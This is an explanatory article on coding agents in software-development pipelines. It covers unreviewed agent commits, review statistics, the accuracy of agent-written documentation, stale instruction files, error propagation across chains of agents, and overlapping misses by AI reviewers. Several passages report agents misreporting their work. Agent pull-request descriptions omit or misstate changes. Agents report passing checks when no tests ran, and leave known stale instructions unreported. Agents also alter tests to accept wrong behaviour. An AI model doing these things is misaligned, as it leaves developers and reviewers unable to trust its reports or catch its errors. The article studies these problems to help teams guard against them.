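Some hooks rewrite files and stage them again. Suppose the online shop's pre-commit hook runs a documentation agent that updates the comments in every file with staged changes. A developer has edited the discount-code file in two places. One edit makes codes expire on time, and the other temporarily accepts every code so the developer can test the checkout page.

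1. The developer stages only the expiry fix and looks over the staged changes.
2. The hook starts, and the agent rewrites two comments in the file on disk, which still contains the test shortcut.
3. The hook stages the file again. Git takes the whole version on disk, including the shortcut.
4. Git records the commit under the message "Reject expired codes".

If this change is released, the shop will accept any discount code, although every tool worked as the team had configured it. Even without the shortcut, the commit would contain two comments the developer had never seen. A linter that ran before the agent would also have checked a different version from the one Git recorded.

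The pre-commit framework sets unstaged edits aside while its hooks run, and it stops the commit if a hook has changed a file. The developer can then read the new edits before staging them. A coding agent that makes its own commits may just stage everything and try again.

Changes can also go unreviewed when an agent commits its own work. roborev's fixing agent can do this after a background review, and a documentation agent can do it after every merge. The developer's next push then includes the agent's commits. An agent may also add a commit to a pull request after a person has approved it. On GitHub, the earlier approval still counts unless the project has turned on the rule that cancels approvals when new commits arrive.

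In the third case, a person approves the change without reading it because an AI reviewer has passed it. This case is the hardest to detect afterwards, since the record shows an ordinary human approval.

### How much feedback AI-assisted changes get

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with and without AI. They started with AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents, and added a baseline of 174,567 pull requests that people had opened in the same repositories during the same period. They used Git's record of who last changed each line to find out which contributors already had code in a project before its first AI-assisted pull request.

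Contributors with no earlier code opened 67.5% of the AI-co-authored pull requests and 61.0% of the ordinary ones, so newcomers were only slightly more common among AI users. The difference in feedback was much larger. This table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many merged pull requests got no comment or review from anyone other than the author or an AI bot:

| Author's earlier code in the project | Written with AI | Written without AI |
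|---|---|---|
| Top half of code owners | 60.7% | 14.7% |
| Lower half of code owners | 57.5% | 23.0% |
| None | 86.8% | 23.0% |

The study's summary gives the share for newcomers using AI as about 80%, which is closer to the 79.0% rate for all merged AI-co-authored pull requests. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes also went through in about four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for those who worked without it.

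Gao and colleagues call the two patterns opposites because, on average, newcomers received the most reviews and comments without AI and the fewest with it. But even without AI, newcomers were more likely than the top code owners to get no feedback at all.

The study can't show that maintainers were careless, because it didn't compare the tasks, and the researchers suspect that people use AI mostly for easy ones. A "newcomer" may also be a regular member of the team, because the researchers measured ownership only once per project. Someone who joined a week after that measurement and then wrote half the code would still count as having no ownership. One project may also strongly influence the results. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports that a single repository supplies 8,911 of the roughly 33,600 pull requests in AIDev's set of popular projects,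 which both studies used.

### What a missing review record proves

A pull request without comments may still have been reviewed. A maintainer may have read every line before merging it, or discussed the change in a chat. Maintainers can also judge a pull request negatively without commenting on it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed, without any comment or review, most of the pull requests they had marked as "AI slop".

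Often the person who merges an agent's change also asked for it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025. In 78.9% of them, one developer did all the reviewing, fixing and merging. This developer has little reason to write review comments, so the code may have been checked even if there is no record of a review. But a missing record does suggest that there was no second person to question what the first took for granted.

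The figures also depend heavily on the sample. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review and another 23% were reviewed only by other agents. When agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories were compared, human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's. A comment telling an agent to fix a failing test shows that a person was involved, but not necessarily that they read the change carefully.

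By this count, 69% of ordinary pull requests had no human review, whereas Gao, Banyongrakkul and their team found that only about 20% of merged ones had no outside human feedback. The two groups used different samples and definitions of feedback. A headline such as "80% merged without review" therefore means little without its definition and a human baseline measured the same way.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked more closely at what reviewers did. They began with 11,048 closed agent pull requests, removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed, and read 717 of the rest. Of the 364 merged pull requests they read, 56 (15.4%) needed explicit help from a reviewer. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, the reviewer committed corrections. Most of the help concerned missing tests, CI settings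 or project conventions rather than the core of the change.

Another 288 merged pull requests, or 79.1%, showed no such exchange. Some of them may have needed no changes, so 15.4% is a minimum for how often a person took part in the review. It is also uncertain which pull requests this figure represents, because the filter should have left only those with human comments, but the paper reports that some rejected ones in its sample had none. The rate varied widely, from 29 of 49 for Copilot to 1 of 167 for Codex, which may reflect how teams use these agents as much as the quality of the agents' code.

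Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied agent pull requests that had no comments at all. These made up 70% of the agent pull requests in popular Python projects. The researchers ran analysis tools on the code before and after 4,762 of these changes:

| Measure | Increased | Decreased | No net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (possible paths through the code) | 36.9% | 3.2% | 59.9% |
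| Code-quality warnings | 30.6% | 9.7% | 59.7% |

The complexity figures look worse than they are because the tool sums complexity across the whole project, so almost any new function raises the total. The study also has no comparison group of changes that people discussed.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that these measures don't explain why maintainers accepted some silent changes and rejected others, but the measures may explain some of the difference. Among Codex's pull requests, which made up 96% of the sample, 46.6% of the rejected changes added quality warnings, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. Perhaps some maintainers read the code but didn't explain their decisions.

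### Does an AI approval make people less careful?

There seems to be no published experiment on whether an AI approval affects how many defects reviewers find. A good test would give all reviewers the same changes with planted defects, show half of the reviewers an AI approval, and count the defects each group found. This would be particularly useful now that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals required on GitHub.

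The indirect evidence is mixed on how readily maintainers accept what an agent tells them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found that 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%) had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the others. However, more than half of the mismatches came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been unfinished drafts that nobody would have merged anyway. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, so maintainers usually merged pull requests even when the description was misleading.

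The most common mismatch was a description of changes the agent hadn't made, which a reviewer can spot quickly. Descriptions that left out significant changes are more dangerous for someone who reads only the summary, and they made up 22% of the mismatches the team classified by hand. The automatic detector missed about 45% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample, so the true rate is probably above 1.7%.

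*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with better-structured descriptions. This could mean that reviewers read less of the code when the summary is neat, but simple changes are also easier to describe neatly, which could explain the faster responses. None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI approval, so a team has no good reason to assume that people will review as carefully after one is added.

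### How accurate is documentation written by agents?

Documentation seems like a safe job for an agent because a wrong sentence can't crash the software. Gao and Chen found that 41.5% of agent pull requests changed documentation. When a pull request had several commits and changed both code and documentation, the agent was 4.7 times as likely to start with the code as with the documentation.

People rarely correct documentation written by agents afterwards. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,478 documentation pull requests by agents with 519 by people, and found only 119 files in which a person's commit followed an agent's. In the 102 files where the person deleted no more lines than the agent had added, an average of 86.8% of the agent's lines survived. This average leaves out the 17 files with the heaviest deletions, and it doesn't measure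 accuracy, because a wrong line also survives if nobody reads it.

Direct measures of accuracy are scarcer and hard to compare. *CodeWiki* (2025) presents a documentation generator that scored 68.79% on its developers' own benchmark, ahead of all the systems they compared it with. The score measures quality against a list of criteria, not the share of sentences that are true. In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether generated documents agreed with each other. A model judged that existing systems contradicted themselves in 13% of pairs of documents that described connected parts of the code. Their own system reduced this by about three quarters by checking each new document against earlier ones, though documents that agree can still be wrong.

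Another method turns a comment into tests and runs them on the code. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) found that code failed more of these tests when the comment was wrong. But for one model's comments, the method scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It can help people choose which comments to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace their review.

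Text that was right when an agent wrote it can also go out of date. This is easiest to detect when a file or function has been renamed. *DocSync* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a function keeps its name and inputs but behaves differently. If the shop moves the expiry time from midnight to noon, every name on the help page still exists in the code, so a simple consistency check won't detect the error.

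Accurate documentation can also cause trouble if the code is wrong. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested the documentation generator OpenWiki on a program that was supposed to apply rules by priority but applied them in the order they arrived. OpenWiki described this behaviour correctly. A coding agent given this description reproduced the fault and failed its task, as it did with no documentation. In the shop, an agent might notice that codes still work a day after they expire and tell customers they have an extra day. A developer who later finds the bug could mistake it for a policy.

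### Wrong text that later agents follow

People who find a wrong path in a README usually look for the right one and may tell a colleague. Coding agents also work around such errors, but they tend to leave the text uncorrected.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how three outdated lines from real instruction files affected two Claude models fixing 22 bugs. The study ran each task with the outdated line, with a corrected one and with the line removed, 732 runs in total. One line explained how to run the project's tests, which had since moved to another folder. Agents used the old location in 78 of the 80 runs that included this outdated line.

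The agents still fixed almost every bug. However, in 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The agent had passed the output through another program to shorten it, and that program's exit status made the failed command look successful. Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an outdated location in 133 runs, but mentioned the problem in the final report in only 21 of them and never suggested a repair. The developer sees a working fix, and the next agent loads the same wrong line. Correcting the line prevented all use of the old locations, while deleting it prevented most, because some agents still guessed the old folder from the project's layout.

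Outdated documentation can also cause errors in the code. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that old specifications led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes at least twice. In one case, an agent calculated damage in a game from figures the project no longer used. The code looked correct, and the error was found only in testing.

These problems may not be very common in instruction files. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 references to files and folders in 3,346 projects and estimates that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. When moving code made references wrong, developers fixed 61% of them, mostly in the same commit. Rules about which part of a program may use another were less reliable. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day someone wrote them, so an agent that reads both the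 rule and the code gets conflicting information.

### Do machine-written instruction files help?

Many coding agents can write their own AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md when a developer starts using them in a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by giving four agents 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written instruction files.

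With machine-written files, the average success rate fell by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The cost rose by 20% and 23%, which was not due to chance. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, also within the range of chance, and increased the cost by up to 19%. They did better than the machine-written files (p = 0.038), but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the team's four comparisons.

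The agents responded to the files by running more tests, reading more files and using the tools named in the text. Almost all the files written by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner. An agent can presumably learn the same things by exploring the project, so the overview mostly adds text to read.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, the study would often have missed even a large effect. In one project, though, Claude Code ran the full test suite less often with the file, which included a warning that the suite took over 20 minutes.

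That warning is a good example of what belongs in these files, since an agent can't easily learn it from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out machine-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to such requirements. The models they tested are about a year old, so newer ones may write better files. A team could let an agent draft the text and then delete everything that a quick search of the project would reveal, which would also leave fewer lines to become outdated.

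### When a change doesn't need a reader

Reviewing every change would leave people less time for the dangerous ones. A person who has to approve 40 spelling corrections a day will probably stop reading them, and may then approve a change to the payment code just as quickly. Small mistakes in a help page are easy to undo. Some evidence also suggests that most unread changes are harmless. Hasan and colleagues found that 98.5% of the silent pull requests they studied left the number of security warnings unchanged. But they used Semgrep, whose standard rules missed most of OpenClaw's known flaws, so an unchanged count is weak evidence of safety.

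The argument is sound if a team can reliably tell which changes are low-risk, but labels aren't enough for that. Yamasaki and colleagues found that 29.0% of the agent pull requests classified as documentation work in AIDev changed no documentation files. Some of these may have edited comments inside code files, which the study didn't count as documentation. But a rule that automatically merged pull requests with this label would also let ordinary code through.

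A better rule depends on which files changed. The shop could let an agent merge corrections to its help pages, but require a named owner's approval for changes to payment code, login code, CI settings and hook configurations. Instruction files should require the same approval, although they look like documentation. So should text about prices or legal rights, since customers may rely on it.

Separate commits make an agent's edits easier to find and undo. The agent should commit under its own name and never add its edits to a developer's commit, which also rules out hooks that stage files again. If a project combines a pull request's commits into one when merging, the shared branch loses this separation, so the team needs to put the agent's edits in a separate pull request.

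Tests can replace some reading of the code, but only if they run. The outdated test command shows why CI should fail when it finds no tests, or far fewer than usual. An agent that changes both the code and its test can make the test accept the wrong behaviour, so someone should also be responsible for changes to existing tests. For documentation, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking file paths automatically, running the documented commands in a clean environment and keeping changes small. *ContextCov* (2026) turns instruction files into checks that block any agent action that breaks a rule. An outdated rule then interrupts the task, so the developer finds out about it immediately.

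None of these checks can detect a wrong expiry hour on the help page unless someone has written a test for it. A team can estimate how many such errors get through by reading a random sample of the changes it merged automatically. If 5% of those changes contain a serious mistake, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The reader still has to recognise the mistake, so it should be someone who knows how the shop is supposed to work.

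## How mistakes grow along a chain of agents

Whether a planner's mistake, such as choosing the wrong midnight, reaches the online shop's help page depends on how many stages there are, how reliable each one is, and whether later stages can detect and fix earlier mistakes.

### A simple model of a chain

Suppose that stage i of a pipeline makes a serious mistake with probability pᵢ, that the stages fail independently, and that no later stage corrects anything. The final result is then right with probability

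(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A chain of five stages that are each right 95% of the time is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so almost a quarter of its results contain a mistake even though each agent looks reliable on its own. If a check after each stage corrects half of that stage's mistakes, each stage's failure rate falls to 2.5% and the chain succeeds 88% of the time. At the same rates, the shop's four agents succeed 81% of the time without the checks and 90% with them.

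Real stages rarely fail independently. They often use the same model and read the same ambiguous request, so they tend to fail on the same tasks. If all five stages failed on the same 5% of tasks, the chain would succeed 95% of the time, compared with 75% if no two stages failed on the same task. The formula's 77% is therefore close to the worst case for these failure rates.

Two checks that each miss 30% of mistakes let 9% through if they are independent, but 30% if they both miss the same ones. A reviewer that shares the coder's mistakes therefore adds less protection than an independent one would.

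Many mistakes also do no harm. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) planted faults in systems that answer questions by looking up documents, and some had no visible effect because the rest of the system compensated for them. In the shop, a planner might name the wrong file, and the coder would open it, notice the error and find the right one.

Other mistakes make a later stage more likely to fail. Kamalı and colleagues describe a hypothetical review pipeline in which an early misunderstanding sends a change to a backend expert instead of a security expert, who might then overlook a vulnerability. A model that assigns each stage a fixed failure rate can't represent this dependence.

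The formula also assumes that work moves in one direction, but a coder and a reviewer may pass a change back and forth several times. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread between agents like an infection. An error spreads faster than the agents correct it when βρ > δ, where β is the rate at which agents adopt errors from each other, δ is the rate at which they drop them, and ρ measures how closely the agents are connected. If each link counts as 1, two agents that keep reading each other's work have a ρ of 1, so an error spreads if they adopt it faster than they drop it. With four agents that all read each other's work, ρ is 3, so they have to drop the error more than three times as fast as they adopt it to stop it from spreading.

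### What the 17-fold figure measures

InfoQ (2026) reported that independent agents can amplify errors by up to about 17 times. The figure comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step combines their answers. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns work to three others and checks their results. In a decentralised team, three agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the other agents talk to each other.

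All five arrangements had the same tools, task instructions and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt (a token is a short piece of text). The current version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, up from 180 in the summary Kim and Liu (2026) published for Google in January.

The exact figure, 17.2, can't be a ratio of failure rates, which is what "error amplification" ordinarily means. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, and no team can fail more than 100%, so a team's failure rate can be at most 1.87 times as high. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows more generally that if agents work on separate parts and any wrong part makes the result wrong, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as a single agent.

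The published factors still stand in the current version, but Kim and colleagues now call them "trace-level". They are estimates, based on the text that agents produce during a run, of how far failures in coordination build up. The study defines a separate task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. This table calculates it from the published success rates:

| Team | Trace-level factor | Failure ratio, all six task sets | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
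|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

An independent team therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. The differences in factual errors were also modest. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than a single agent, and the other three kinds of team made 22.7% fewer on average.

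The trace-level factor by itself also didn't predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements (p = 0.66). They attribute the differences between teams mainly to coordination overhead. They also applied one factor per kind of team to every task set, so the figure of 17.2 is not specific to software.

Two of the six task sets involve software. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs reported on GitHub, single agents solved 52.2% of the tasks and the teams between 44.4% and 51.1%. On Terminal-Bench, where agents do jobs on the command line, single agents solved 34.4%, independent teams 35.0% and centralised teams 27.8%. The study used 20 tasks from each set, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each model's score, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

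Sharing a fixed budget also disadvantages the teams. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so it could use far less text per turn. A company that gives every agent a full budget may get better results from a team, but it pays several times as much.

None of these teams is a chain like the shop's, in which each agent works from the previous agent's output. The agents in the independent team, which has the highest factor, never see each other's work. The study is good evidence that adding agents often doesn't help, but it can't show how much a planner's mistake grows by the time it reaches the help page.

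### How a wrong number becomes harder to find

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tracked mistakes through a real chain of four agents that answered 140 questions about company accounts. A researcher extracted figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first stage, a program altered 346 numbers, most by 15% to 40%.

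The paper describes four states that a wrong number passes through. In its example, Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion, but the pipeline receives $71.2 billion:

| State | What the text contains | Errors GPT-4o noticed | Errors missed by a check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | Costs of $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 24.6% |
| Derived | A rise of 8.3% | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Narrative | An explanation that blames supply problems for the rise | 53.2% | 89.3% |
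| Invisible | The reviewer's approval | 50.9% | – |

GPT-4o still noticed about half of the errors in the final text without seeing the filings, so "invisible" is an exaggeration. But the decline makes sense, because anyone with the filing can check $71.2 billion against it in seconds, while checking a percentage means finding both years' figures and repeating the calculation.

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a simple program compared the numbers in each agent's output with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. With these checks at all three handovers, 16.2% of the wrong numbers survived to the final report, compared with 60.7% without checks. The other 39.3% in the runs without checks disappeared by themselves, for example because a later agent didn't use them, which is further evidence that many early mistakes do no damage.

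Singh and Pawar treat the miss rates as transition probabilities in a Markov model, where the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. Based on this model, they advise teams to put the first check directly after the first stage and the second check after the second stage, and to leave out the third check if money is short.

The advice to check early is sensible, but the reported rates make late checks look less useful than they are. The published margins of error indicate that Singh and Pawar divided each check's catches by all 346 planted errors, even though the agents had removed many of them in response to earlier checks. Only 24.6% of the errors remained when the third check ran. It flagged 10.7% of the original total, or roughly four in ten of those remaining. By the same calculation, the first check caught about 78% of the errors present when it ran, and the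 second about 74%.

The second check also seems to have helped by repeating the first one's warnings. After the first check, 70.2% of the wrong numbers still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 24.6% in the writer's output after the second. Yet the second and third checks together raised new warnings about only 1.5% of the errors. Apparently agents often ignored a correction the first time and followed it when they received it again. The experiment never ran the first check alone, so it can't show that a single early check would be enough.

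The checks also tended to miss the same errors. If the misses were independent, 10.6% of the errors would have got past all three checks, but 23.1% did. A program that misreads an unusual number format at the first handover will probably misread it at the next one too.

A check at the end of the pipeline barely helped, with 58.4% of the errors surviving, but this followed from the experiment's design, because no agent came after the check to correct the errors it flagged. A real pipeline could send the report back or refuse to publish it. All the errors also started at the first stage, which favours early checks. If the shop's four agents were equally likely to make a mistake, three quarters of the mistakes would happen after a check on the plan.

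In 87 of the 266 cases in which an early check intervened, the agents removed the wrong number but never added the right one, and the reports scored lower for quality. A check should therefore supply the correct value in a form that the next agent can copy.

### Going back to the original request

The reviewer in that pipeline never received the filings, so it couldn't compare the report with them. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much such access matters. They use "re-derivability" to mean how much of its required information a stage can work out again from the original problem.

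The researchers' pipeline solved 120 math word problems in four stages. The first agent extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third carried it out and the fourth formatted the answer. In the strict version, each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's message. The researchers then planted a bogus step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. In other runs, they also showed the original problem to one, two or all three of the later agents.

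| Model | Pipeline without a fault | With the fault | With the fault, later agents see the problem | One direct call, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 51.7% |

Showing the later agents the original problem raised the share of correct answers by 23 to 39 percentage points. To test whether the longer prompt alone caused the gain, the researchers replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. Accuracy rose as more of the real words were left in, so the gain came from the problem's content.

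Most of the benefit came from showing the original problem to the agent that came right after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, this added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used 918, and showing the problem to the other two agents as well helped only slightly more. Passing on the full history of earlier outputs without the original problem did not help. That history contained the planted fault, and with Llama it made the results worse.

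Bu and colleagues also added an inspector agent to look for errors. An inspector that could see the original problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points compared with one that saw only the first agent's output. Adding an inspector without access to the problem can be worse than having none. When there was no fault to find, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and by 13 with Llama. With both Qwen models, it didn't change the outcome of any problem.

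Part of the gain from showing the original problem was unrelated to the fault, since doing so also raised the healthy pipeline's accuracy with Qwen3-14B from 56.7% to 86.7%. For that model and for Llama, the study couldn't show that it helped a faulty pipeline more than a healthy one. The extra benefit after a fault was clearer in two other versions of the pipeline, one with three stages and one that passed on the full history.

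An agent that sees the whole word problem can solve it alone and ignore the other agents. The paper acknowledges this and describes the repair as effectively a single call. The repair works because the problems are short and have one right answer. A documentation writer who receives the shop's original request can check what it says about expiry, but can't easily use it to tell whether 400 lines of code are correct. The models were also small and ran without their extended reasoning, so larger ones may recover more often without help. Still, the principle should apply to any single fact that a later agent can look up.

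### Bugs that outlast the task

Mistakes also spread through the code itself, because a bug stays there after the task is finished and affects later work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) measured this with 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. A milestone is a group of commits that together deliver one feature or improvement. Some milestones depend on earlier ones, so an agent can start them only after finishing those.

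In one version of the test, an agent received a correct copy of the project for each milestone. In the other, it kept building on its own earlier code. Scores were above 80% in the first version, while the best score in the second was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones when building on its own code.

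The shop's pipeline carries the same risk as this experiment because, in both, each step builds on work that nobody has confirmed. The difference is that the experiment has one agent doing many tasks in a row, while the pipeline has several agents working on one task.

The decline may feel less steep to a user than it looks in the scores. The score combines the share of required new tests that pass with a measure of how many old tests the agent has broken. An average milestone has 17 new tests and more than 6,200 old ones. By the paper's formula, an agent that passes all 17 new tests but has broken 100 old ones, under 2% of the total, scores about 26%. If one early bug causes those 100 failures, it can keep lowering the score at later milestones until someone fixes it, even if the agent's new work is perfect.

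Deng and colleagues separated these effects by following each broken test through later milestones until it passed again or the run ended, a record they call an error chain. For Claude Opus 4.6, inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems as the project went on. The agent kept adding new features at a fairly steady pace, but damage to existing features accumulated.

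Another model compared the agent's changes with the real ones and attributed about 57% of the events in these chains to logic errors, where the agent had changed the right part of the program but done so incorrectly. It attributed the rest to missing pieces and unnecessary edits. These figures depend on how accurately the model classified the errors. A test can reveal a logic error before the next task begins.

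Among models from the same vendor, those that read and searched more of the code tended to score higher. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests. These are correlations, and stronger models may simply both work more carefully and score higher.

The benchmark can't show whether an agent has copied an old bug into new code or the old bug is just keeping old tests failing. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a test that could. Researchers would plant a fault in merged code, let an agent complete its own task on top of it, then repair the original fault and check whether an error remained in the agent's work. A pilot with twenty pairs of recorded changes failed because a recorded change can't react to a new fault. The experiment needs live agents, and the paper lists it as future work.

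### The shop's four agents

When the planner interprets "expires on Friday" as midnight in London, anyone who works at the shop in Los Angeles would easily spot the mistake in the plan. The coder then turns the plan into a time comparison, which is harder to read. Finally, the documentation writer tells customers that codes expire at 4 p.m. on Friday, which is midnight in London but looks like a deliberate business decision.

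The best time to catch this mistake is before the coder starts. The planner could list the facts that the rest of the work depends on, such as the hour, the time zone and which codes the change affects, with a source for each. Ordinary code can check some of these against the shop's settings, and a person can confirm the others in less than a minute. This is much quicker than reviewing the whole plan, and it covers the mistakes that every later agent would inherit.

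Every agent should also receive the original request word for word, starting with the coder. But the request alone won't correct this mistake, because it doesn't mention a time zone. Bu's agents could recover because their word problems contained everything they needed. In the shop example, the time zone is either in the settings or known only to a person, so the agents need access to the settings and permission to stop and ask.

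The coder's test also needs a source other than the plan. If the coder takes the expected hour from the plan, the test will pass and make the mistake look correct. A better test uses an example from the request or the requester, such as a code that must still work at 9 p.m. on Friday in Los Angeles.

The reviewer should see the request, the plan and the change, and first check whether the plan fits the request. A reviewer that compares the code only with the plan has the same limitation as the inspector that couldn't see the problem.

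The documentation writer comes last, but its mistakes can still spread, because later agents may treat a false help page as a description of how the shop is meant to work. It should take the expiry rule from the confirmed list of facts and check the code against it. If the two differ, it should report the difference instead of describing whatever the code does.

After each change, CI should run all the old tests, and the team should fix any new failures before giving the pipeline its next task. Deng's results suggest that postponing these repairs makes later work harder, since agents struggle to finish any task completely in a damaged project.

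### When one agent is the better choice

For a change as small as the discount codes, a single agent could plan the work, write the code and update the help page. It would have the original request throughout, so nothing would get lost in a handover. In Bu's tests, one direct call beat the four-stage pipeline on three of the four models and did about as well on the fourth. A three-stage pipeline only matched the direct call.

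Kim and colleagues found that adding agents usually stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This is partly unavoidable because a high score leaves less room for improvement, but the pattern was their most robust result. It also appears in individual models on SWE-bench Verified, where the small model GPT-5 nano improved from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. Most development teams now use models that do well on ordinary coding tasks by themselves, so they have less to gain from adding agents.

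The structure of the work also matters. In the same study, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at analysing companies, where one agent could study news, another filings and a third operations. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step changes what the next one has to work with, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Most code changes are closer to the Minecraft task, although checking 40 separate modules for the same outdated function is closer to the company analysis.

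These rules won't settle every case. Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back. But for three newer models on web research tasks, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, and a simpler kind of team did better with all three. A company can run 50 of its own finished tasks through both set-ups at the same total cost, then compare how many results pass the tests and how much a person has to correct.

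Separating agents can also improve security, as the CapScope experiment showed. A team that splits the work for this reason can still give every agent the original request, but it must treat a request from a stranger as untrusted text at every stage.

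## When agents check each other's work

Many teams add a second AI reviewer, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the defects in the online shop's code. Together they miss 4% if their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2), but close to 20% if they miss mostly the same ones.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, the share of defects that both miss is

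m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers that always miss the same defects. With m = 20% and r = 0.5, both miss 12%. A weaker check can then be the better addition. Tests that catch only half of all defects, but independently of the first reviewer, would let just 10% through.

Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 15% of clean commits, together they flag almost 28%. A team could block a commit only when both reviewers object, which reduces false alarms to about 2%. But then a defect gets through whenever either reviewer misses it, which happens 36% of the time if their misses are independent.

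### Do different models miss different defects?

SRLabs found that different models reported different problems in the same code, but nobody knew how many defects that code contained. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on a known set of 150 errors, planted in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers were fresh sessions of Claude and three models from other companies.

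Of 150 errors in one round, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed 65, whereas independent reviewers with the same scores would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.3. At that correlation, the shop's two reviewers would both miss about 9% of defects, rather than the 4% expected if they were independent.

The mixed pair did clearly better than two Claude reviews, which found only 64 errors between them, but not clearly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the mixed pair's advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer.

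The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by comparing its wording with a Korean description of each error, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

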